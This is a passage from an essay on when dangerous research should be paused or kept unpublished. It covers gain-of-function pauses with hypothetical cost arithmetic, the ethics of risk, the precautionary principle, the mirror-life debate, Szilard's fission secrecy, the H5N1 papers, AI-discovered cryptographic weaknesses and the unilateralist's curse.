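American investment would also do little to improve safety at laboratories in other countries that repeat a published experiment. Inglesby said Gryphon had estimated that as many as 70 laboratories might take up this kind of work within 10 to 15 years. A new high-containment laboratory makes the disputed experiments safer, but the same money could fund universal vaccines or faster vaccine production, which would help against both natural pandemics and laboratory escapes.

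A government can also invest and pause at the same time. It could improve facilities for all pathogen research while holding back the few experiments that could start a pandemic, and then decide whether the improvements were good enough to let those experiments begin.

### A break-even rule

In principle, a pause is worth its cost when:

*expected harm avoided > value of the benefits delayed + harm caused by the delay itself*

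When a pause delays a treatment, people can die whom the treatment would have saved. A pause can also cause harm if, for example, experienced staff leave or research moves to less careful laboratories. Only the harm that a pause prevents should be weighed against these losses, because a pause that just postpones a risky experiment also just postpones any accident.

The following numbers are all hypothetical:

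- Ten laboratories plan to work for ten years each, or 100 laboratory-years in total.
- Each laboratory-year carries 200 expected deaths from a possible escape.
- Each year of delay in getting the results costs 3,000 lives.
- Research stops for two years, and the laboratories then do all the work they had planned.
- Staff losses and displaced research cause another 2,000 expected deaths.
- Better containment, developed during the pause, cuts the risk of later work by 80%.

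A pause would reduce the programme's expected deaths from 20,000 to 4,000, avoiding 16,000. It would also cause 6,000 deaths by delaying results and 2,000 through the other effects, so on balance it would save 8,000 lives.

If the pause produces no safety progress, the laboratories run the same risk two years later, so the pause prevents no deaths and leads to 8,000. It would fail the test even if the laboratories never made up the lost two years. Cancelling 20 laboratory-years would prevent 4,000 deaths, half as many as the pause leads to, and the public would also lose whatever the laboratories would have discovered in that time.

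Suppose, as in Segal's alternative, the laboratories could keep working and reach the same 80% improvement after two years. They would cause 4,000 expected deaths in the first two years and 3,200 in the remaining eight, for a total of 7,200. Pausing would then avoid only 3,200 deaths.

| Hypothetical case | Deaths avoided by pausing | Deaths caused by pausing | Net effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
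| Only a pause makes containment 80% better | 16,000 | 8,000 | Saves 8,000 lives |
| The pause brings no safety progress | 0 | 8,000 | Costs 8,000 lives |
| Laboratories improve just as much while working | 3,200 | 8,000 | Costs 4,800 lives |

In the first case, the pause must cut the risk by 40% to break even. A review that permanently rejected the most dangerous experiments could achieve this without better equipment, and Gryphon's finding that a few kinds of experiment carry most of the risk suggests that the review might need to block only those few. This is the best defence of the 2012 and 2014 pauses, which ended with new procedures but no proof of safer laboratories. Their value depends on whether the procedures screened out much risk, and HHS reviewed so few projects after 2017 that they may not have.

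The result also depends heavily on the accident estimate. With an 80% improvement and the other numbers unchanged, the pause breaks even at 100 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz's estimate of 16 is well below that, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, 2,000, is 20 times the break-even point. Two people who agree about the rule and the benefits could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they use different accident estimates.

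The rule also treats a small chance of an enormous disaster as equal to a larger chance of a smaller one. Selgelid constructed an example to show why someone might object. Without the research, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. With the research, which can lead to better control measures but could also cause an accident, there are 9.66 million expected deaths. Judged by expected deaths, the research should proceed, even though it adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills at least a billion people.

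Selgelid gives the example of a bet on one roll of a die in which you lose $100,000 on a six and win $20,001 on any other number. You would gain 83 cents on average, but most people would be foolish to accept because they could lose their homes. A government that is equally cautious about pandemics could give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and it would then take less expected harm to justify a pause.

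### Who bears the risk?

The break-even rule adds up deaths regardless of who dies. A laboratory worker who handles an altered virus has training, protective equipment and some choice about taking the job, while someone who catches the virus on a bus three weeks later has none of these.

In *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015) observe that research ethics has concentrated on people who take part in experiments, while institutions have treated laboratory accidents as an occupational health problem. They argue that the principles protecting human subjects should also apply to research that endangers the public. They draw on the Nuremberg Code, which judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Under the code, an experiment must promise results for the good of society that no other method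 could provide, and its risk must be proportionate to its humanitarian importance.

This argument uses the code's rules on benefits and alternatives, and does not require every exposed person to consent, since nobody could get consent from the whole world. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that a strict consent requirement would also rule out much of ordinary life, because driving down a street endangers people who never agreed to it. He proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Roads, for example, benefit both drivers and pedestrians.

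Whether everyone gains from pathogen research is less clear. Selgelid quotes the law professor Alta Charo, who expected the benefits to go disproportionately to people who are better off or live in wealthier countries, where health care is better. Selgelid thought Hansson's rule was too strict if it forbade any unfairness, since a small unfairness might be worth accepting for a large gain in health. He preferred to say that the fairer the system, the more acceptable the risk.

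Selgelid built his own framework in the same way. It has eight criteria, and a project can do better or worse on each:

- **Research imperative:** how important the question is.
- **Proportionality:** how likely the work is to answer the question and bring benefits that outweigh its risks.
- **Minimisation of risks:** how confident people can be that no safer research would do as well, and whether the researchers have taken reasonable precautions.
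- **Manageability of risks:** how well the world could control the harm if something went wrong.
- **Justice:** how fairly the risks and benefits fall, and whether anyone would compensate the victims of an accident.
- **Good governance:** how far the decision reflects the public's values and its attitude to risk.
- **Evidence:** how good the information behind the decision is.
- **International outlook:** how far other countries accept the work and have a say in it.

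The suspended tuberculosis studies would do well on most of these criteria, because they address a leading cause of death and doctors have drugs to treat anyone an accident infects. The ferret experiments also addressed an important question, but they do worse on manageability, because an influenza virus that spread well among people would be very hard to contain. Their score on minimising risk depends on who is right in the dispute about safer alternatives.

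Selgelid's approach avoids having to decide exactly how much risk is too much, but it sets no point at which research must stop. It also doesn't weight the criteria, so it can't settle how to judge a project that scores well on six and terribly on two. Selgelid wanted public deliberation to settle such questions. His framework is more useful for ranking projects than for deciding whether to start a pause.

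Scientists sometimes object that pauses restrict scientific freedom. Selgelid thinks refusing to fund research with public money is easier to justify than censoring it, because a refusal does not directly interfere with what scientists do or say. Taxpayers may also have better uses for the money. Freedom is therefore a weak objection to a funding pause and a stronger one to a legal ban. The objection is also weaker when the research endangers people outside the laboratory. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the promise of knowledge alone cannot justify risking other people's lives. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman called it unethical to put so many members of the public at risk and then consult only scientists.

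A more practical version of the objection is that officials who demand a health benefit in advance would block a lot of valuable basic biology. The tuberculosis suspensions show that this objection is persuasive against broad definitions, but it is weak against a narrow pause. Lipsitch told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the controversial research is a small category, and Imperiale, who is much more sympathetic to the field, told Undark that there had been "very, very few examples".

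People who are already ill have a stronger claim than the scientists. They did not consent to a pause either, and they may lose a treatment because of it. Jernigan complained that Gryphon's assessment seemed to give theoretical accidents more weight than the real toll of seasonal influenza. One could reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so a death from a laboratory escape should count for more. Even then, the tuberculosis suspensions would be hard to defend, because continuing the research carried so little risk.

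The ferret influenza experiments have no comparable group of patients waiting for the results. Their main benefit would come in a future pandemic, and only if the results led to better vaccines or an earlier response. Under Hansson's test, someone in a country with a lot of tuberculosis and few hospitals would have good reason to accept the risk of the suspended tuberculosis studies. That person would have much less reason to accept the risk of the influenza experiments, since any pandemic vaccine would probably reach wealthier countries first.

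## Should research stop before its danger is proved?

The break-even rule requires estimates of how often accidents would happen and how many people they would kill. Those estimates are poor for altered influenza viruses, and an organism that nobody has made has no accident record. People who want to stop such research anyway usually appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that society may act against a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real.

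### Weak and strong precaution

The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. Under the declaration, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form appears in a statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. That statement calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens any harm to health or the environment, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

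Few people object to the weak form, but a government could accept it and still do nothing. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes critics' complaint that the principle is either vacuous or irrational, depending on how it is read.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejected the strong form of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. For example, a pause on influenza research might leave the world without a vaccine when a natural pandemic arrives. Applied consistently, the strong form would require both the researchers and the people proposing a pause to prove that their choice is safe. Neither group can, so it forbids both the experiment and the pause.

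Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the principle shifts the burden of proof but doesn't require zero risk or rule out weighing trade-offs. A company that must study its product's dangers before selling it can still sell it after doing the studies. This answers the objection that the strong principle forbids everything, but not the harder question of what to do when both continuing and stopping research could end in catastrophe. Influenza research raises that question because wild viruses keep evolving whether or not scientists study them. Sunstein's objection is much weaker when only one choice could plausibly be catastrophic.

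### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for proof has its own problem, which Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course easily but cannot predict its effects on society. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the effects are obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, which make it hard to change. A city could have planned around the car quite cheaply in 1900, but nobody then could have predicted the traffic and smog of 1970.

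Mirror life fits the first half of the dilemma well. Two chemists raised the danger in *Science* in 1992, but the warning had little effect. In 2018 the US National Science Foundation gathered synthetic biologists to think up new projects, and one idea was to create mirror cells. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalled in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that 80 or 90 specialists were in the room and "not one of us thought this was a bad idea". The next year the foundation awarded two grants, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

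The specialists missed the danger partly because it lay outside their fields. A University of Minnesota biologist who had worked on one part of the mirror-cell problem wrote in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the team had no expertise in environmental science or medicine, and that no mechanism existed to warn them. The dilemma therefore looks a little less severe than Collingridge thought, because some of the knowledge they lacked already existed in 2018. A few immunologists and ecologists might have supplied it if they had been at the workshop.

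Collingridge preferred to make decisions that people could correct later rather than rely on better forecasting. A ban on mirror life does well by that standard, because a government can repeal a ban but nobody could remove a microbe that had spread through the world's soil. But governments can be slow to correct their restrictions, as the US funding pause of 2014 showed.

### Why scientists fear mirror life

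Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Chemists call this property chirality. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed DNA. In a mirror organism, both would be reversed.

Living things recognise one another's molecules largely by shape, and a mirror-image molecule often doesn't fit, just as a left hand doesn't fit a right-handed glove. Immune systems, the viruses that kill bacteria, and many antibiotics all depend on this kind of recognition.

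In December 2024, 38 scientists described the dangers of mirror bacteria in *Science*. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), summarised a separate 299-page technical report. The group included immunologists, ecologists and several people who had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most had initially doubted that the risk was serious. They concluded that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems would largely fail to respond, and might spread through the environment because few predators could attack them. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species.

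The evidence is indirect. Experiments show that mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies and that they resist being cut up, which immune cells normally rely on to display pieces of an invader. James Smith, who co-wrote the article, pointed out at a later workshop that patients who lack one important immune pathway often die young. But the experiments did not test whole mirror bacteria. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, replied to the article in *Nature* the following September. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) noted that bacteria also contain sugar chains called glycans, whose handedness varies more in nature. The immune system might therefore respond more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to its proteins alone.

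*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), an article in the magazine The Biologist, reports computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. It describes the evidence on whether they could evade immune systems as less certain. Scientists therefore have a specific reason to fear mirror bacteria, but no direct evidence of how dangerous they would be.

Nobody can make a mirror cell yet. Biologists have not even assembled an ordinary living cell from non-living parts, and a mirror one would be much harder to make. Zhu's group spent nearly four years making a single fragment of a mirror protein, and a bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components.

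Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least a decade away, and Ireland estimates 10 to 30 years. The Congressional Research Service reports that achieving it within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, suggest that a concerted effort with $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps helped by AI, might achieve it sooner. A single very rich donor could pay the lower sum, so a ban on government funding alone might not stop the work.

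### A ban that better containment would not end

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating them and funders not to pay for it.

This condition for ending a pause differs from those of earlier pauses. The scientists at Asilomar restarted most of their work by using weakened bacteria that should die outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues rejected similar safeguards for mirror bacteria because evolution or human error could defeat a built-in weakness, and someone could later make a version without it. They also thought that drugs and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, since nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem. Because they doubted that any safety practice would be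 good enough, they proposed that the work begin only if the danger turned out to be much smaller than they feared, rather than once safety practices existed.

The law professor Alta Charo criticised open-ended conditions of this kind at a September 2025 workshop in Washington, whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). She gave the example of a 2015 international summit, whose organisers advised against heritable human gene editing until there was a "societal consensus" but never defined what that meant. She called a moratorium without criteria a veiled call for prohibition.

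Her criticism also applies to "compelling evidence". Tests on mirror molecules could show that immune systems respond better than expected, but not how a living mirror bacterium would fare in a forest or an ocean. The ban would prevent anyone from making one to find out. The condition may therefore be impossible to meet for the ecological fears. It would be more candid to call the proposal a ban that scientists should review from time to time.

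Safety research can continue in the meantime. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has drawn up a list of experiments, backed by grants, that would test whether the fears are justified without bringing mirror life closer to being created. Nield (November 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror organisms in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*.

### Who should have to prove what?

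Countries place the burden of proof differently. Charo told the workshop that the United States has traditionally allowed a new technology until someone justifies forbidding it, while Europeans are more inclined to assess the risks first. The burden also varies by product within the United States. Regulators presume that a new drug may be dangerous, so a company has to satisfy them before selling it. They presume that a new food is probably safe, so most foods go straight to market and come off it only if someone finds a problem.

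Irreversible harm is a good reason to require evidence of safety first, as regulators do for drugs. A regulator can withdraw a harmful food from shops and learn from the mistake, but a mirror bacterium that spread worldwide would leave no chance to apply the lesson. The size of the possible harm also matters. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people would carry 8,000 expected deaths. To justify that risk, it would have to save more than 8,000 lives that no safer method could save, even before counting future generations or other species.

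A critic could use this arithmetic to stop almost anything by imagining an apocalypse and giving it a tiny probability. Zhu similarly objects that if such distant possibilities justified moratoria on basic research, they would also justify restrictions across biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science.

One answer is that irreversibility should shift the burden of proof only when the danger has a specific mechanism that independent experts have examined and could not dismiss. Mirror bacteria probably meet that test. Cuéllar and colleagues report that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. The weakness of the case for creating them also matters. Adamala and colleagues found few benefits that would require a living mirror bacterium, since chemists can already make mirror molecules in other ways.

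At the workshop, Imperiale, the Michigan virologist, proposed judging risky experiments by whether they address a problem that matters to humanity, whether a safer method would do, and whether the work can be safe and secure. Gerald Epstein of RAND, a US policy research institute, objected that this was not enough if the risk was "credibly ending multicellular life on Earth". According to the proceedings' paraphrase, Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify a risk that was *clearly* catastrophic. Mirror life is credibly catastrophic but not clearly so, so someone who would stop only clearly catastrophic research would let the work continue.

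The lower standard is more reasonable for a living mirror bacterium. Wrongly permitting one may do irreversible damage, which is worse than delaying a possible manufacturing method through an unnecessary ban.

### Zhu's case for waiting

Zhu argues that today's research on mirror molecules should not be restricted for what it might make possible much later. But he also writes that prohibiting the creation of anything that could endanger health or the environment "should be uncontroversial", and he has joined more than a dozen researchers in a voluntary effort to set ethical limits.

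That research has practical uses that don't require living mirror cells. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly and reacts to them only mildly, so a dose can last longer. Zhu says dozens of these molecules are in development as possible drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases. He also mentions calorie-free sweeteners and durable enzymes that break down plastic.

He compares an early ban to forbidding alternating current long before cities had electricity, or molecular cloning long before it produced insulin. The first comparison is weak, because an electrical accident is local and engineers can switch the current off. The second is better, since early fears about recombinant DNA proved exaggerated. But biologists paused some of that work in 1974 and still produced human insulin in bacteria four years later.

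The blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) draws on an essay by the biotechnology writer Alexander Titus to describe a cycle in which scientists imagine a disaster, officials consider bans, the disaster never happens, and the research proves beneficial. This record is a reason to be sceptical of new alarms. It is weaker evidence about a disaster that could happen only once, because ignoring one correct alarm could do more harm than heeding all the false ones.

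Zhu instead proposes adaptive governance, which means updating the rules as knowledge grows. He suggests a checkpoint when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would still be much harder to make, so he thinks governments would have time to act.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject adaptive governance for mirror life. They argue that there are few reliable warning signs and that the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. Zhu's checkpoint is at least a warning sign that everyone would notice. But nobody knows how much time it would leave, and international rules take a long time to establish. Cuéllar and colleagues recall that six countries agreed in January 1946 that the new United Nations should set up a commission on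 atomic energy. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not take effect until 1970.

### Where to draw the line

Nearly everyone in this dispute would allow mirror molecules as medicines and forbid living mirror bacteria. They disagree about the research in between.

Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, thought the *Science* article had left this too vague. The group includes the social ethicist John Evans and two biologists who had signed the article. They feared that some people might think everything short of a finished bacterium was acceptable, while others might think any research that could ever contribute to one was forbidden. They argued for a precautionary principle that means "look before you leap", with agreed points at which researchers stop and reassess.

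They argue that nobody should be able to cross a good stopping point without noticing, and that people should be able to see a moral reason for it. Their example, which has held for 50 years, is the line between editing genes in a patient's body and making changes that the patient's descendants would inherit. A rule that allows gene editing only for "serious" diseases works less well, because people disagree about which diseases are serious.

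Of the five possible limits considered for mirror-life research, a ban on making a mirror ribosome has attracted the most attention. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. Evans and colleagues suggested that making a mirror one could be prohibited for now, because a mirror cell could not live without it and nobody could make one without knowing it. But Zhu has been working towards a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, and says it would probably speed up drug discovery drastically.

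The National Academies workshop did not settle the matter. Participant Andrew Ellington thought a mirror ribosome might be a red line, while another participant, Joel Schneider, pointed out that large technical obstacles might still separate it from a living organism. Others said that it was too early to choose risk-reduction measures, or that experts first needed a research agenda to narrow their differences. These were individual opinions, not findings of the Academies. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisers include eleven people who co-wrote the *Science* article, sponsored the workshop, but the range of views in the proceedings suggests that the fund did not dictate the result.

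A RAND scientist wanted a much wider margin than Evans and colleagues did. In a reply in Issues in Science and Technology, the scientist argued that people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot do the basic research themselves, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them". Stopping points that legitimate researchers can later vote to cross would not achieve this. The scientist accepted that a wide "firebreak" might prevent some useful science. The argument is the best one for restricting research whose own aims are harmless, but it has no clear limit and, taken far enough, would halt a great deal of biochemistry.

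The US funding ban applies only at the last of the possible lines, the creation of a mirror organism. The US government added mirror life to its 2026 policy in a footnote that reads, "This includes creation of mirror organisms." Because the policy covers research that "seeks" a forbidden outcome, a project with that goal should be ineligible now, even though it could not yet succeed. The National Science Foundation probably could not award its 2019 grants today. The footnote does not define a mirror organism or mention ribosomes. A drug company's work on mirror molecules seems to fall outside the ban, but a mirror ribosome project might need special review if officials thought it had a realistic chance of leading to an organism.

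### What stopping early gains and loses

Banning the creation of mirror bacteria now would disrupt little, because Cuéllar and colleagues know of no one who is trying to create them. No laboratory would close, and no patient's treatment would be interrupted. A ban could be harder in twenty years, when companies might have invested heavily in the work and governments might suspect one another of pursuing it as a weapon. RAND's strategy therefore calls for the United States to approach China and other scientific powers early, and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so.

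The main danger of acting early is a badly written rule. Charo recalled that bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often covered embryo research by accident, because legislators had defined a fetus as starting at fertilisation. A careless ban on "mirror biology" could accidentally cover drug development. Governments could write more precise rules if they waited and learned more, but the most informative evidence about mirror bacteria would come from creating and studying them.

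These considerations favour banning the creation of mirror organisms now while continuing to allow mirror drugs. If the fears prove exaggerated, the main loss will be a delay in one possible way of manufacturing molecules that chemists can already make. Zhu's checkpoint is compatible with the ban and would be a sensible time to review the rules on earlier research.

The mirror ribosome is harder to decide on, because forbidding it could slow the discovery of useful drugs. Zhu wrote in 2025 that his group was still years from making one. Researchers could use that time to test how immune systems respond to mirror proteins and glycans, and governments could keep them from finishing a ribosome until the results are in. A normal immune response would greatly weaken the case for stopping there, but it would do less to justify making a living mirror cell, which might still spread among organisms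 that could not eat or infect it.

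## Can knowledge be too dangerous to seek or to publish?

The RAND scientist who wanted a wide buffer between permitted research and mirror life worried more about what a laboratory might publish than about what it might release. A laboratory can destroy a vial of virus, but nobody can make thousands of readers forget a paper. Once someone has made a dangerous discovery, only secrecy can contain it, and a leak can't be undone.

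Scientists can therefore hold back either by not looking for an answer, which is a pause in the usual sense, or by finding it and telling only the people who need it. If withholding works, it sacrifices less than a pause, because the few who know the answer can prepare defences. But it works only if they all keep quiet and nobody else finds the answer too soon.

### Kinds of information hazard

Much of the vocabulary for information hazards comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Several of the types he distinguished in *Information Hazards* (2011) matter for research.

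| Type | What creates the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | The blueprint of a nuclear weapon |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, or proof that something is possible | News that another country has built an atomic bomb |
| Attention hazard | Pointing to one danger among many that are already public | A report naming the attack a country is least ready for |
| Enemy hazard | An opponent learns something useful | Spies copy a new weapon |
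| Development hazard | Progress in a field gives people harmful new abilities | Early research in nuclear physics |

Removing the methods from a paper reduces the data hazard but leaves the idea, which may be all a skilled reader needs. Clumsy secrecy can also add an attention hazard, because an opponent who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

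Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, since ignorance has dangers too. He noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he did not conclude that scientists should generally publish less. A society that does want to act can spend less on research into certain subjects, which requires no censorship. He suggested that outsiders help choose those subjects, because scholars tend to think their own field deserves support.

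### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about atomic secrecy before anyone knew how to release the atom's power. In 1933 he realised that if an atom struck by a particle gave off two more particles, and each of those struck another atom, the chain reaction could release enormous power. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts how he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

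Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming it was real.

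In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They submitted their own papers the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, but Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to have the journal hold the papers. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority.

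Szilard and his friends now tried to organise physicists everywhere outside the dictatorships. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was clearly safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

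The French refused. Weart gives several reasons:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- His group thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and feared losing the money to develop it if others published first.
- They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.
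- They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- A press release had wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced the main result.

In April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began supporting research.

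Physicists in the United States began keeping nuclear research secret in 1940, before the country entered the war. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a reactor and persuaded colleagues to hold back other work. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had shown that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made it a promising material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but a senior Columbia physicist took Szilard's side. Later that year, German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it.

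In June 1940 a journal printed a paper that described the first step towards making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Its authors had not seen the connection to weapons. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist, set up a committee to read American papers on fission before publication. He told journal editors that he expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled publication across the whole field, with no government involvement.

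Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing and few physicists still thought the danger was remote. He also had a position at the National Academy of Sciences, and he needed only a few journal editors to cooperate, whereas Szilard had needed every leading laboratory to do so. Weart thought that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but a better reactor material would have removed only one obstacle to a German bomb. The secrecy also had a drawback for the Allies, since British scientists too regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

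### The bird flu papers

The two teams that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets had already submitted their papers when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed them in late 2011. The board unanimously recommended publishing the main conclusion without the methods or details that would let someone repeat the work. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the board's explanation. The board judged that the possible harm from full publication was unusually large and outweighed the benefits, but thought the conclusion alone would still warn governments to prepare for a natural pandemic. It called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

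The government and the journals accepted this on the understanding that health agencies and influenza researchers with a legitimate need could see the missing parts. In February 2012, WHO asked 22 participants, including the researchers, how to arrange this, and they concluded that it could not be done in the time available. Nobody had a system for sending the details securely to laboratories in many countries, or for deciding who qualified. The experiments had used well-known techniques, so experts could probably work out what was missing.

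The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers, new data and a classified briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Yoshihiro Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data and methods in Ron Fouchier's paper with some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side of the split vote.

| Question | The 12 in favour | The 6 against |
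|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the paper soon? | No, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the viruses did spread that way and seemed as harmful as the original strain |
| Would the details help to watch for dangerous wild viruses? | Yes, and new field data had made this more likely | Not soon, because surveillance was too slow and wild viruses might evolve differently |
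| Would withholding cause harm? | Yes, because other countries might stop cooperating if the United States held back useful health information | They agreed that cooperation mattered, but not that it required publication |

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a leaked letter that the meeting had been "one-sided". According to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*, he objected that the board had heard how useful the mutations would be for surveillance but not how well surveillance worked. Export-control law would also have prevented anyone from sharing the withheld details abroad. One member said the board would have preferred to keep its original advice but had decided this was not feasible.

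The reversal is therefore weak evidence that full publication was safe. The majority did have new information about how harmful the viruses were, but the board also had no workable way to withhold the details. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers that spring and summer.

Both sides wanted a secure way to share sensitive results, and the board said that researchers and funders should deal with such problems well before a paper is ready to print. The 2026 US policy partly follows this advice. A project's plan for reducing risk can include warning journals before the authors submit a paper. The US government also suggests that journals consider stricter review for potentially dangerous work, but leaves that choice to them.

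### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects messages, payments and passwords with mathematical problems meant to be too hard for attackers to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased AI models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* did not name the affected algorithms. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose.

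The statement still told people how to protect themselves. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers. An organisation can switch to those standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, also stresses agility, the ability to replace any algorithm quickly when it fails.

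Anthropic had chosen differently in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without giving criminals anything to attack.

Since the companies have published so little, outsiders cannot judge how serious the December findings are. Both companies and the US government say there is no immediate threat to the public. But the National Security Agency warned, in a passage quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Switching to a new algorithm cannot protect messages that someone has already copied.

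The case for searching for the mathematical weaknesses was stronger than the case for the ferret experiments. The companies pointed out that the weaknesses "have always existed", so refusing to look would have left them for someone else to find. The ferret experiments also revealed something about nature, but they created new viruses.

### The unilateralist's curse

One person can release a secret even if nearly everyone else who knows it wants to keep it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this makes harmful disclosures too likely even when everybody means well. They imagine several groups that could each publish the same discovery. Each group estimates, with some random error, whether publication would do more good than harm. The group with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, because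 the discovery becomes public if even one group publishes it.

Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value, as Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*.

Suppose that publication would in fact be harmful, and that each of *n* independent groups has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead. The chance that one group holds back is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore:

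*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

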